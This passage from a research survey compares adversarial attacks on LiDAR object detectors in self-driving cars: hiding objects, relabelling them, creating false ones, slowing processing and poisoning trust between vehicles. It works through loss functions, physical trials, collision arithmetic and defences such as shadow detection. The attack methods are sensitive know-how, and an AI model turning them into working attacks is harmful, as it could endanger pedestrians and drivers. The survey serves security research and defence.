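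The attack works backwards from the forecast. It first looks for a box error $\delta$, made up of a shift and a turn, that minimises

$$L_{\text{path}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert \tilde Y^v(\delta) - P^v\rVert_2$$

where $\tilde Y^v$ is the parked vehicle's forecast path, $P^v$ is the approaching car's planned path, and the average runs over different speeds $v$ of that car. A second term keeps $\delta$ close to errors that simulated objects had already produced. Most of those were shifts of up to 1 m, and some boxes pointed backwards. The attack then picks the object locations whose measured error comes closest to $\delta$.

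On 100 nuScenes scenes with PIXOR as the detector, the "collision rate" reached 63%. This rate counts forecasts in which the parked vehicle's path crosses the approaching car's planned path, not actual crashes. With a much smaller search, more than half of the car's planned paths changed enough to count as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

Lou and colleagues then placed two A3-sized pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove past with a 32-beam LiDAR at 5 or 10 km/h. They counted a trial as a success if the planned path moved by more than 1 m on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none of 10 when the cardboard was placed randomly. That control makes the result more convincing than many of the physical tests of hiding. However, the team fed recorded data into the driving software, so the trials show only planned manoeuvres, not actual braking.

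The attack's success depended on the positions of the cardboard and the approaching car. Moving the cardboard by 10 cm reduced the success rate to three trials in five, and moving it by 30 cm reduced it to one in five. When the car drove 1 m to the left or right of its expected line, the attack succeeded in five of ten trials. The effect also fades once the car has passed the chosen point, because the altered frame becomes part of the history, where it has less influence.

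Some of the false states are physically impossible, which gives a defender something to check. For a vehicle with wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$, the largest possible change of heading in time $\Delta t$ is

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the speed of the tracked vehicle. With the team's values of 2.5 m and 1 radian, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s can turn by at most about 36° in half a second, so a box that reverses direction must be wrong. The check flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes, and replacing the suspicious states lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. The check can't detect a box that shifts sideways without turning. Averaging five runs of the detector with random variation lowered the rate further, to 18%, but took much more computation.

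### Tracks and trust between connected vehicles

According to Lou and colleagues, earlier attacks that targeted the tracker itself did so by altering camera images. A more recent attack inserts an object to create conflicting LiDAR tracks in different vehicles. Connected vehicles can share what they detect, and some systems guard against false reports by trusting a vehicle less when it disagrees with the others. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this protection against an honest vehicle. Its attack, TrustFlip, aims to lower the targeted vehicle's trust score by using an object that this vehicle misses from behind while others detect it from the side.

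The loss combines hiding from one set of angles with staying visible from another:

$$L_{\text{view}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\in\Theta_v}\big[-\log(1-c_\theta)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\in\Theta_n}\big[-\log c_\theta\big]$$

$c_\theta$ is the detector's confidence from angle $\theta$. $\Theta_v$ is a 5° cone behind the object, and $\Theta_n$ contains the other vehicles' angles. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance hiding the object from the targeted vehicle against keeping it visible to the others. These aims conflict wherever beams from the targeted vehicle and the others hit the same surface. When the team optimised a plain box for both aims, the targeted vehicle missed it in 73% of frames, but the others detected it in only 37%.

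TrustFlip therefore starts with shapes that already achieve one of the aims. One shape is a car mesh in which only part of the surface, mainly at the rear, may change. Another is a pair of parallel, car-length panels, so beams from behind pass between them while beams from the side hit a panel.

In simulation with PointPillars, the targeted vehicle detected an ordinary car in 91% of frames and the altered car in 9%. The other vehicles' detection rate fell less, from 75% to 61%. MATE, a defence that compares tracks over ten frames, marked the targeted vehicle as untrustworthy in 88% of sequences with the altered car, compared with 13% with an ordinary car. On real recordings with simulated objects added, the figures were 55% and 28%. The altered car had almost no effect on LUCIA, a defence that compares the networks' internal features, because averaging over larger areas blurs a disagreement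 about a single object. The parallel panels affected LUCIA more. In the setting where they worked best, it marked the targeted vehicle as untrustworthy in 57% of frames, compared with 37% with an ordinary car.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that TrustFlip lowers average precision by up to 6.0 percentage points. The largest drop occurred with LUCIA, but lost trust can hardly explain it, because LUCIA distrusted the targeted vehicle in 33% of frames with the altered car and 32% with the ordinary one. Much of the drop probably occurred because the altered car is harder for every vehicle to detect.

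As a defence, each vehicle can run the same consistency check on its own data and report uncertain regions to the other vehicles, which then ignore those regions when assessing it. This cut MATE's false accusations in the PointPillars test from 88% to 29%.

The physical evidence covers only the first step. The team built full-size, unoptimised versions of the panels and of a flat board mounted behind a car, and recorded them with a stationary LiDAR. PointPillars missed both from behind but detected them from the side. The optimised shapes have only been printed at 1:35 scale, and no test has shown that such an object makes real connected vehicles lose trust in one another.

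### Processing time

A correct detection is of little use if it arrives too late. In *SlowLiDAR*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023, Liu, Wu and colleagues tried to increase the time a detector needs to process one sweep. The network does a nearly fixed amount of work, but the time taken by the final step, which removes duplicate boxes, depends on how many candidate boxes it receives.

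That step takes the most confident box, removes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the rest. If 1,000 candidates all overlap, one round of 999 comparisons is enough. If none overlap, the step makes 499,500 comparisons. The attacker therefore wants many confident boxes spread across the scene. The loss has a part for each requirement:

$$L_{\text{slow}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \max(T-C_n,\ \kappa) + \frac{\alpha}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{S_i S_j}}{D_{ij}},\ \psi\right)$$

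$N$ is the number of candidates, $C_n$ is the confidence of candidate $n$, and $T$ is the threshold below which the detector discards it. $S_i$ is a box's area, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two boxes' centres, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the parts. The limits $\kappa$ and $\psi$ prevent the optimiser from further optimising boxes that already have high enough confidence scores or are far enough apart.

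The table shows the effect of adding up to 3% more points to KITTI sweeps. Both columns give multiples of the normal value, and the times were measured on the faster of two graphics cards.

| Detector | Candidate boxes | Total processing time |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO3D | 480× | 96× |
| PIXOR | 46× | 49× |
| Complex-YOLO | 553× | 37× |
| SECOND | 188× | 3.7× |
| PointPillars | 157× | 3.3× |
| VoxelNet | 34× | 2.9× |

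Much of the difference comes from the software. Detectors that removed duplicates in Python were generally more vulnerable than those that did so in C++ or on a graphics card. At PointPillars' original speed of 62 sweeps per second, a 3.3-fold increase in processing time would raise the time per sweep from 16 ms to 53 ms, still less than the 100 ms between sweeps of a sensor that turns ten times per second. The attack had little effect on PointRCNN, which already produces thousands of candidates per sweep and limits how many it passes on.

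Liu, Wu and colleagues manipulated only digital points, and the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists their attack as digital. In one test, they restricted the points to the directions in which a LiDAR can measure, and PointPillars still produced about 91 times as many candidates. But each point could still move independently along its beam, which the points on a solid object can't do.

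The number of points needed is another obstacle. Three per cent of a 120,000-point sweep is 3,600 points, and a half-metre cube at 20 m returns about 32. An attacker would need more than 100 such cubes to supply that many, and would have to spread them out to produce separate boxes.

*SlowPerception* (2024) carried out a physical version of the attack against cameras, using a projector to delay perception by 2.5 seconds on average. About 99% of the delay came from the tracker, which had to follow some 1,900 tracks, and only 1% from removing duplicate boxes. SlowLiDAR's measurements don't include tracking, so they may understate the delay that many false boxes would cause in a complete driving system.

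## Which goals are harder to achieve

To compare how hard these goals are, it is better to start with what each requires of the detector's output than with how often researchers have reported it. They have reported hiding objects far more often than changing their class or creating false ones, but this partly reflects which goals they chose to study.

### What each goal requires

Suppose a detector gives each candidate box a score between 0 and 1 for every class and reports the box if its highest score is at least $\tau$. Let $s_{k,c}$ be the score of candidate $k$ for class $c$.

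- **Hiding** succeeds if $s_{k,c} < \tau$ for every class and for every candidate that fits the target.
- **Relabelling** succeeds if at least one candidate still fits the target and has its highest score, $\tau$ or more, for the wrong class. No surviving candidate may report the original class, or the detector could output both.
- **A false object** appears if at least one candidate in the chosen place scores $\tau$ or more for the class the attacker wants.

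Creating a false object is arguably the easiest goal, because the detector only has to output one false box. Hiding an object would be harder, because every box for it has to be removed. Changing an object's class would be hardest, because a box has to change class while staying in place.

But the number of conditions doesn't measure how far each score has to move. A score $s$ is the sigmoid of a raw score, $\ln\big(s/(1-s)\big)$. Suppose candidates on a car score 0.9 and a candidate on the empty road scores 0.01. The table gives the change in raw score that each goal would need.

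| Threshold $\tau$ | Hiding: lower each candidate from 0.9 | False object: raise one candidate from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the score of the candidate on the road has to change twice as much as the score of each candidate on the car. At 0.1, which Zhu and colleagues give as the default for PointPillars in their AE-Morpher paper, hiding the car needs the larger change. The size of these changes doesn't directly measure how hard each goal is, because changing an object's shape can affect some scores much more than others.

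The conditions for hiding are also linked, because candidates on the same car depend on largely the same points, so a change that lowers one score often lowers the rest. A distant pedestrian with two candidates scoring 0.55 might disappear after a slight disturbance, while a nearby car with hundreds of candidates is much harder to hide. This fits PointRCNN's resistance to attacks close to the sensor.

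How hard relabelling is depends heavily on the two classes. The nine-cell Apollo cluster described earlier had class totals of 3.9 for "vehicle" and 3.8 for "pedestrian". A shift of just over 0.1 between the totals would change its class, whereas hiding it would require its mean positiveness to fall from 0.59 to 0.1, so relabelling this cluster is probably easier than hiding it. For a full-size car, the "car" and "pedestrian" scores are rarely so close, and the pedestrian score would have to be the higher one in a box that fits a car.

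The order of difficulty therefore depends on the detector and its threshold, the number of points on the target, and the classes involved.

### Why headline rates cannot be ranked

With LiDAR-Adv, Cao and colleagues succeeded in 32 of 45 hiding trials (71%) and 12 of 16 relabelling trials (75%). The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how uncertain such a rate is. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it runs between

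$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. This gives about 57% to 82% for hiding and 51% to 90% for relabelling. (The exact method behind the slightly wider interval given earlier for relabelling is more cautious.) The interval for hiding lies entirely inside the one for relabelling, so the data can't show which goal was harder.

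The calculation also treats the trials as independent random samples, but the team chose the placements of the 50 cm cube for hiding and the shapes and labels for relabelling. Hiding and relabelling are different kinds of task, and no formula can correct for that. Using the 75 cm cube instead would lower the hiding rate to 51% and make relabelling look easier.

Success rates from different papers are even less comparable, because some aren't the share of trials that succeeded. Cheng and colleagues, for example, define attack success rate as the relative loss of average precision.

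A success rate also depends on how much the attacker may change and how well they choose what to change. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) studied this for attacks that hide cars 5 to 8 m from the sensor. It divided the sensor's view into wedges 1° wide and simulated altering the points inside selected wedges. To choose the wedges, it estimated how much each part of a car contributes to detection and combined the estimates from many scenes into one map.

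When You and colleagues altered the most influential wedges first, PointPillars' recall on KITTI fell to zero with 30 wedges. When they chose wedges at random, they needed 50. A test limited to 30 wedges could therefore make the same goal look easy or hard, depending on how the attacker chose them.

### Hiding and creating on the same detectors

A comparison is more informative when one team pursues both goals on the same detectors with the same data. Yang, Cheng and colleagues did this for hiding objects and creating false ones in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (AutoSec workshop, 2022). (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who printed roadside objects.) They simulated a laser that adds fewer than 100 points to KITTI scenes and assumed that the attacker had the detector's parameters. Each added point had to stay on one of the sensor's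 beams, and the optimiser could change only its distance.

To hide an object, they added points above it, where the points wouldn't block the beams reaching it. To create an object, they added points in an empty space 10 m ahead of the sensor. They tried to hide 100 objects of each class and to create objects in 100 scenes.

| Detector and goal | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, hiding | 100% | 100% | 84% |
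| PointPillars, creating | 22% | 42% | 29% |
| SECOND, hiding | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| SECOND, creating | 99% | 99% | 18% |

Which goal was easier depended on the detector. Averaged over the classes, hiding was more successful on PointPillars (95% compared with 31%), while creating was more successful on SECOND (72% compared with about 50%).

The averages combine classes with different results. For cars, hiding succeeded more often than creating on both detectors. Creating had the higher average on SECOND only because the attack succeeded almost every time at creating pedestrians and cyclists.

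Yang and colleagues suggest that hiding worked better on PointPillars because its vertical columns combine the added points with those of the target below, whereas SECOND's voxels separate points at different heights. They think false cars were hard to create because the attack started with points scattered throughout a car-sized box, while the points on a real car lie mostly on its surface. If so, the low rates for cars may be due more to the starting points than to the goal itself. The attack by Wang, Li and colleagues, which started from a car-like shape, produced false cars far more often on PV-RCNN.

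The loss for creating may also have made that goal harder than necessary. It sums over the ten candidates that overlap the chosen place $B_w$ most:

$$L_{\text{create}} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} -\text{IoU}(B_k, B_w)\,\log s_k$$

The slope with respect to a candidate's raw score is proportional to $1 - s_k$. With equal overlap, a candidate with $s_k = 0.05$ therefore has a slope of 0.95, and one with $s_k = 0.40$ has a slope of 0.60. The optimiser pushes hardest on the lowest-scoring candidates, although one successful box would be enough. The hiding loss, which is the same as the one Tu and colleagues used, by contrast puts the most weight on the most confident candidates. This difference could explain part of the gap between the goals.

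As with other digital attacks, these results don't transfer directly to inserted objects. Here the points can even float unsupported above a car.

### Adding and removing points in driving sequences

The most extensive comparison is *ATLAS*, the June 2026 benchmark for laser spoofing, which doesn't cover adversarial objects. It tests the same nine detectors against attacks that add or remove points, using 195 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. The attacks last 32 sweeps at a time, about 3.2 seconds.

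For injection, the benchmark replays 100 to 1,000 recorded points from a real vehicle 15 to 20 m ahead of the sensor. Some false vehicles keep a fixed position relative to the moving car, while others stay in one place on the road. For removal, the benchmark deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on a real vehicle. Across all settings, injection succeeded 7% to 54% of the time and removal 50% to 100%.

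This doesn't show that hiding an object is easier than creating a false one. Removing a target's points leaves the detector with almost no data on it, so the detector can miss a vehicle even if nothing misled the network. An inserted object usually leaves many of the target's points in place.

The scoring rule also widens the gap between injection and removal. Injection succeeds only if a reported box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the intended false vehicle, while removal succeeds if no box reaches 0.7 with the real one. The car-sized box in the earlier example, which was 0.8 m too far forward, would count as a failed injection but a successful removal. Raising the threshold can only lower the success rate for injection and raise it for removal.

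Comparing detectors within each attack is more useful. The table shows results for the densest injection at a fixed place on the road and for removal over a 60° sector. Clean accuracy is mean average precision without an attack.

| Detector | Frames used | Clean accuracy | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
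| CenterPoint, four-frame version | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, eight-frame version | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The benchmark's main finding is that detectors with higher clean accuracy tend to resist removal better and injection worse. But the number of frames a detector uses fits the pattern at least as well as accuracy. DSVT is more accurate than the four-frame CenterPoint, yet it was less vulnerable to injection and more vulnerable to removal. The four multi-frame entries also share a component, since MSF and PTT take their proposals from the four-frame CenterPoint, so they provide less independent evidence than four unrelated detectors would.

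The paper's preferred explanation for the injection results is a common training technique that copies objects from one scene and pastes them into others. This gives a network more examples but also trains it to accept vehicles whose points don't fit the surrounding scene. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report retraining a detector without the pasted objects. Instead, it added a memory module to a detector called PHiM. Removal then succeeded less often in all six settings, while injection succeeded more often in five of six. This shows that a change that makes one goal harder to achieve can make another easier, but it supports the training explanation only indirectly.

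### Whether newer detectors resist better

Most experiments with inserted objects used detectors that are now several years old. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., July 2026) compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. PointPillars and PillarNeSt use vertical columns, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels.

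The team altered nuScenes and Waymo point clouds digitally. The table shows the relative fall in average precision for cars on nuScenes under three of the five attacks.

| Detector | Points added | Points shifted | Points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| CenterPoint (older) | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

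Chandorkar and colleagues' data support the claim that newer detectors don't consistently resist attacks better than older ones, which is narrower than their conclusion that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. PillarNeSt lost much less precision than PointPillars when the attack added points near cars, but twice as much when the attack shifted points. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, added points reduced PillarNeSt's precision by 54.8%, compared with 36.5% for PointPillars.

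A relative fall doesn't show which detector performs best under attack. Before the attack, PointPillars had a mean average precision of 35.9 on nuScenes and PillarNeSt had 66.9, so PillarNeSt could lose a larger share and still score higher.

Added points barely affected CenterPoint here but produced false vehicles in *ATLAS*, where the attacks had a different goal. Chandorkar and colleagues measured how far added points stop a detector from finding real objects, while the injection attacks in the benchmark imitate a vehicle that doesn't exist. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a detector can resist one kind of attack and be vulnerable to the other.

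Most of the errors in the 2026 study were missed objects, not false ones. Three of the attacks were designed to lower a combined measure of class probability and IoU, which favours missed objects, so this result is weak evidence that disturbing a point cloud usually hides objects. The study's success rate can't be used to compare hiding with relabelling, because an attack succeeds if the detector either assigns the wrong class or has confidence below 0.15.

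Chandorkar and colleagues tested a black-box attack that usually reduced precision by less than 2.6%. They take this as evidence that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but they tested only one such attack and tightly limited the changes it could make. Other black-box attacks, which search for effective object shapes and locations, have hidden many cars from other detectors.

### Size, viewing angle and fabrication

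Even if two goals require equally large changes in a detector's scores, one may be much harder to achieve with a physical object.

Being large is usually a disadvantage for an object that hides itself, but an object that hides its host has to be large enough to affect the detector's candidate detections for a whole car. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack failed when they restricted an object's visible area during optimisation, although they could shrink the object afterwards by rebuilding its surface. A false object can be much smaller than the car it imitates, but it still has to return enough points to be detected. The size needed to change an object's class depends on the original and target classes, and the physical evidence is too limited to give a range.

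Hiding an object has to work from every direction from which a vehicle could hit it. The AE-Morpher tests from a neighbouring lane reached an angle of only about 19° at 10 m, so they don't cover a vehicle approaching from a side road. Changing an object's class requires the same coverage if the object is to stay misclassified as the vehicle moves. A false object may need to work from only one direction if the attacker cares about only one lane.

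More beams generally make objects harder to hide, as Li and colleagues found for pedestrians carrying props. But more beams could help an attacker who uses a small false object at long range. Chandorkar and colleagues caution against treating a dense point cloud as protection in itself, because attacks that shift points still worked well on Waymo's 64-beam data.

How hard an adversarial object is to make depends more on the attack method than on the goal. Zhu and colleagues put the price of a 3D printer large enough for one of their original objects at nearly $30,000, but their simplified version cost less than $15 in materials and could be made by hand. Attacks that optimise the location of ordinary objects don't need custom shapes, but placement matters more.

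### Lasting over many sweeps

A car approaching an object at 50 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to go from 40 m to 15 m away. In that time, a sensor turning ten times per second completes 18 sweeps. Suppose one attack hides an object in 90% of sweeps and another creates a false object in 10%. If sweeps were independent, each attack's overall chance of success would depend on how many detection boxes the software needs before it acts.

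| Software acts after | Hiding, 90% per sweep | False object, 10% per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 15% | 85% |
| Three boxes in a row | 99% | 1% |

If one box is enough to register an object, a hiding attack has to succeed in all 18 sweeps, while a false object has to appear in only one. Requiring three boxes in a row makes the false object harder to achieve than hiding. Results from real sweeps are correlated, since a shape that works at one distance often works a few centimetres closer, but the rule still affects which goal is harder. Changing an object's class also has to overcome any smoothing of the class over time, so an occasional wrong class may have no effect.

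Detectors that use several frames may soon stop detecting a hidden object, but they can recover quickly once the attack stops. In *ATLAS*, removing points over a 40° sector succeeded against the four-frame CenterPoint about 47% of the time after one attacked frame and about 90% after four. The rate fell to about 15% as soon as the current frame was clean, even though the other three frames were still missing points. A hiding attack therefore has to keep working in each new frame.

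Mirror experiments show why tests of different goals need the same driving conditions. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors to remove a traffic cone from the point cloud and to add false points. In the removal trials, the car stood still with the cone 4 m away behind a mirror, and the cone's points disappeared at every mirror angle tested. In the addition trials, the car approached from about 20 m away at 8 km/h. False points appeared in every trial, but only over a range of distances that depended on the mirror's angle and area.

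Removal looks more reliable in these trials, but Yahia and colleagues didn't test whether it lasted as the car moved. They also measured changes in the point cloud, so the trials don't give comparable rates of missed and false boxes. The two goals also need different defences. MirrorGuard, software from Bouferroum and colleagues, removes false points created by a mirror, but deleting points can't restore a cone that the sensor never measured.

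## What each goal could do to a moving vehicle

A wrong box changes how a car drives only if the tracker accepts it, the prediction module forecasts some movement from it, and the planner changes the car's path or speed in response. These steps filter out some errors and prolong others, so the goal that is easiest to achieve on a single sweep may not be the one that causes a crash.

### Starting and dropping tracks

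*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a typical tracker starts a track only after the detector has reported an object in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. The tracker drops a track only after $R$ consecutive frames without a matching box, so brief misses don't end the track.

Requiring $H$ detections in a row helps an attacker who hides something and hinders one who creates a false object. If $H$ is 3 and the detector reports an object in 20% of frames, the chance of three detections in a row within ten independent frames is about 5%.

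Results in successive real frames are not independent, so a false car can start a track even when the attack's success rate over the whole approach is low. In the road test of Shadow Hack, the mirrored sheet made PointPillars report a false car at 10 m and 15 m but not at 5 m or 20 m. If the sheet works everywhere between 10 m and 15 m, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a sensor turning ten times per second records three or four false detections in a row, enough to start a track when $H$ is 3.

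Once the software is tracking an object, the second count makes the object harder to hide. The table gives the chance that a detector misses an object in $R$ frames in a row, again assuming that frames are independent. The first three settings come from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), and the last comes from Jia and colleagues.

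| Tracker | $R$ | Object hidden in 90% of frames | Object hidden in 98% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 5 | 59% | 90% |
| Apollo | 6 | 53% | 89% |
| Research tracker | 40 | 1.5% | 45% |
| Camera tracker at 30 frames per second | 60 | 0.2% | 30% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking. This holds for their setting of $R = 60$ frames but not for Apollo's. At $R = 6$, an attack that hides an object in 90% of frames has a 74% chance of ending its track within ten frames. The attack is easier if the object is hard to detect from the start, since the software may never begin tracking it.

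### Hiding something in the car's path

For a car or a person in the lane ahead, the arithmetic supports the view of Tu and colleagues that missed detections are the most problematic errors. A car with speed $v$, reaction delay $t_d$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², this is 6.9 m plus 16.1 m, or about 23 m. If the software first detects a stationary obstacle at a shorter distance $d$, the car hits it at

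$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - v\,t_d)}$$

as long as $d$ is more than the 6.9 m that the car covers before it starts to brake.

| Obstacle first detected at | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 23 m | 0 km/h |
| 20 m | 22 km/h |
| 16 m | 33 km/h |
| 12 m | 41 km/h |
| 8 m | 48 km/h |

A hiding attack that fails at close range can still cause a serious collision because the vehicle brakes late. Tracking makes the delay longer. If the tracker needs three detections and the first comes at 12 m, the vehicle travels another 2.8 m during the two extra sweeps, which raises the impact speed from 41 to 46 km/h.

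Some planners also will not brake very hard. According to ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, this module of the current Autoware software cancels a planned stop if it would need stronger braking than a set limit. To stop for an obstacle first detected at 12 m, the car in the example would have to brake at about 19 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. A separate emergency function would have to slow the car as much as possible.

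Hiding is the worst goal only when the hidden object poses a danger. If a detector misses an empty cardboard box, the car drives over it, which may well be safer than braking for it in traffic. The shapes printed for LiDAR-Adv would be a serious hazard if they were solid and a minor one if they were hollow plastic, but their hiding rate would be the same. Hiding a car parked well outside the lane may have no effect. The success rate that Tu and colleagues report covers cars in any position, including many that the vehicle would never have hit.

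### Braking for something that isn't there

The harm from a false object depends mostly on the traffic behind. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² for a car that doesn't exist, and another car follows one second behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. With a gap of more than 1.5 s, the second car stops in time.

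That collision is not much slower than the 41 km/h impact in the hiding example, but its consequences are probably milder. Seat belts and crumple zones protect the people in both cars, and two cars of equal weight share the change in speed. The pedestrian in the hiding example has no such protection. A false object also causes a collision only if another car is following closely, while hiding a person in the lane can cause one without a second car.

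Autoware's braking limit protects the car from some false objects, because the module would cancel the stop for a false car that appears too close. Stopping for a false car first reported at 15 m would require braking at about 12 m/s² from 50 km/h, but only about 3 m/s² from 30 km/h, which is a firm but ordinary stop. A false car that appears only at 10 to 15 m, like the one in the Shadow Hack road test, may therefore matter more in slow traffic, unless a separate emergency function reacts to it.

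Once the module accepts a false obstacle, other rules can prolong the error. According to ROS Index, if the nearest obstacle that the car is stopping for disappears from the detections, the module keeps it for a set time. This helps when a real obstacle is detected only intermittently, but it also makes a false obstacle last longer.

### A box in the wrong place

Jia and colleagues found that moving a bounding box can affect tracking more than removing it. Their attack on camera images erases the box around a car and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the new box to the existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the correct box returns, it may be too far from the track's predicted position to match.

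In tests on recorded video, manipulating three frames in a row succeeded almost every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The false track can survive for $R$ frames, or 2 s in the tested setup, while the real car has no track for $H$ frames, or 0.2 s.

These durations suggest that a parked car that seems to pull out is more dangerous than a car ahead that seems to leave the lane. A car that reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² slows from 50 to about 18 km/h in 2 s. Losing track of the car ahead for 0.2 s adds only 2.8 m to the stopping distance, which matters mainly when the gap is already too short. Lou and colleagues' cardboard attack used LiDAR boxes to produce a similar false movement.

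### What a wrong class changes

An object's class affects driving mainly through rules that treat road users differently. In Apollo, these rules begin with prediction. *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Baidu, describes how the software chooses a prediction model by obstacle type and priority. For a pedestrian, Apollo predicts the next four seconds of movement with a model that considers other people nearby. For a vehicle that needs caution, it uses a network that combines a map with the vehicle's past positions. For other vehicles, it predicts which lane or junction exit they will take. Apollo then extends or generates all these paths to cover eight seconds.

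Apollo's *How to add a new evaluator in Prediction module* includes an example configuration that selects the model by obstacle type and lane status, such as a vehicle on a lane. daobook's *PREDICTION PREDICTOR*, a copy of Apollo documentation, lists separate predictors for movement along lanes and for free movement, as well as an empty predictor that gives the obstacle no predicted path.

The most dangerous class error is therefore probably labelling a pedestrian who is about to cross as a vehicle. Suppose the person is 1.8 m from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, while the car is 30 m away at 50 km/h. If the software forecasts the crossing correctly, the car stops with 7 m to spare. If it instead predicts that the person will move along the lane, and reacts only when they enter the path 1.3 s later, the car is by then 12 m away and hits them at about 41 km/h. This is the same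 result as in the hiding example, although the detector reported a box throughout. It is a worst case, because a prediction model might still detect the sideways movement.

A wrong class might even make Apollo ignore the person. The blogger hs867785578, in *dig into apollo prediction*, writes that Apollo considers any obstacle that is in a rectangle around the car, on a lane or near a junction, and also considers pedestrians who are near a lane. By these rules, Apollo could ignore a person who meets only the last condition if the detector called them a vehicle. These are one reader's notes on the code, so they are weaker evidence than Baidu's paper.

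For a stationary object in the lane, the class should matter much less. daobook's *Planning Speed Bounds Decider Introduction*, also copied from Apollo documentation, describes a step that plots every obstacle on a graph of distance along the path against time. The planner then uses the graph to choose a speed that avoids the occupied regions. A crate that blocks the lane occupies the same region whether its class is "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "unknown", provided the software forecasts no movement for it.

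An object's class has more influence in Autoware. Its stop module considers only the object types listed in its settings and applies a separate sideways margin to unknown objects. A crate near the edge of the path could therefore trigger a stop under one class but not another. The module stops for vehicles only if they are stationary, but for other objects even if they are moving. If a detector misclassified a moving car ahead as a pedestrian, the software might plan a stop when it should follow the car.

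Autoware has separate rules for crossings. Its *Crosswalk* documentation lists separate switches for stopping for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects, but none for cars. A pedestrian misclassified as a car would not trigger this rule, though the general stop module might still react. Autoware also slows and stops once for a pedestrian on a crossing without traffic lights, whatever the pedestrian's speed, so a harmless object misclassified as a pedestrian there could make the vehicle stop for a few seconds. Changing an object's class can therefore have the same effect as hiding it or creating a false object, depending on the two classes and the location.

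### What can still reveal a hidden object

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes how to find hidden objects by their LiDAR shadows. In an area 10 m wide and 30 m long ahead of the car, the method divides a thin layer near the ground into 30 cm cells and groups the empty ones. It then follows the lines from these cells back to the sensor. If points along those lines lie outside all of the detector's boxes, the method groups them into an obstacle without a class.

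In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched shadows to 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects. Most of the objects it missed were near the edge of the area, and their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of the false positives were real objects that KITTI doesn't label, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The nearest edge of the method's box was on average 1.8 m from the true edge. In the stopping example, an error of that size could noticeably change the impact speed or turn a stop into a collision.

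The test included no adversarial objects. The team imitated hiding by deleting the object's label and assumed that a real attack would leave the shadow intact. That assumption is reasonable for a sculpted crate, but an attacker who also injects laser points could fill in the shadow. Because the method took 36.5 s per scene, the team suggests using it for analysis after a drive.

A faster option is to group nearby points into obstacles without classifying them. The shadow paper notes that Autoware can do this and that comparing these groups with the detector's boxes could expose a hidden object. A half-metre cube returns about 32 points at 20 m, enough to form a group whatever its surface looks like. A mist cloud would probably also form one, so the car might brake for the cloud instead of missing the vehicle behind it. However, harmless things form groups too, so a car that brakes for every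 group will brake unnecessarily even when there is no attacker.

Cameras and radar can also reveal a hidden object if they fail independently of the LiDAR. Radar uses radio waves, which a metal car reflects well regardless of small details in a rooftop object. But attackers can target several sensors at once, as Zhu and colleagues did with LiDAR, camera and radar. The fusion rule must also let the working sensor overrule the others, and this makes false objects easier to create.

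### From missed boxes to crashes

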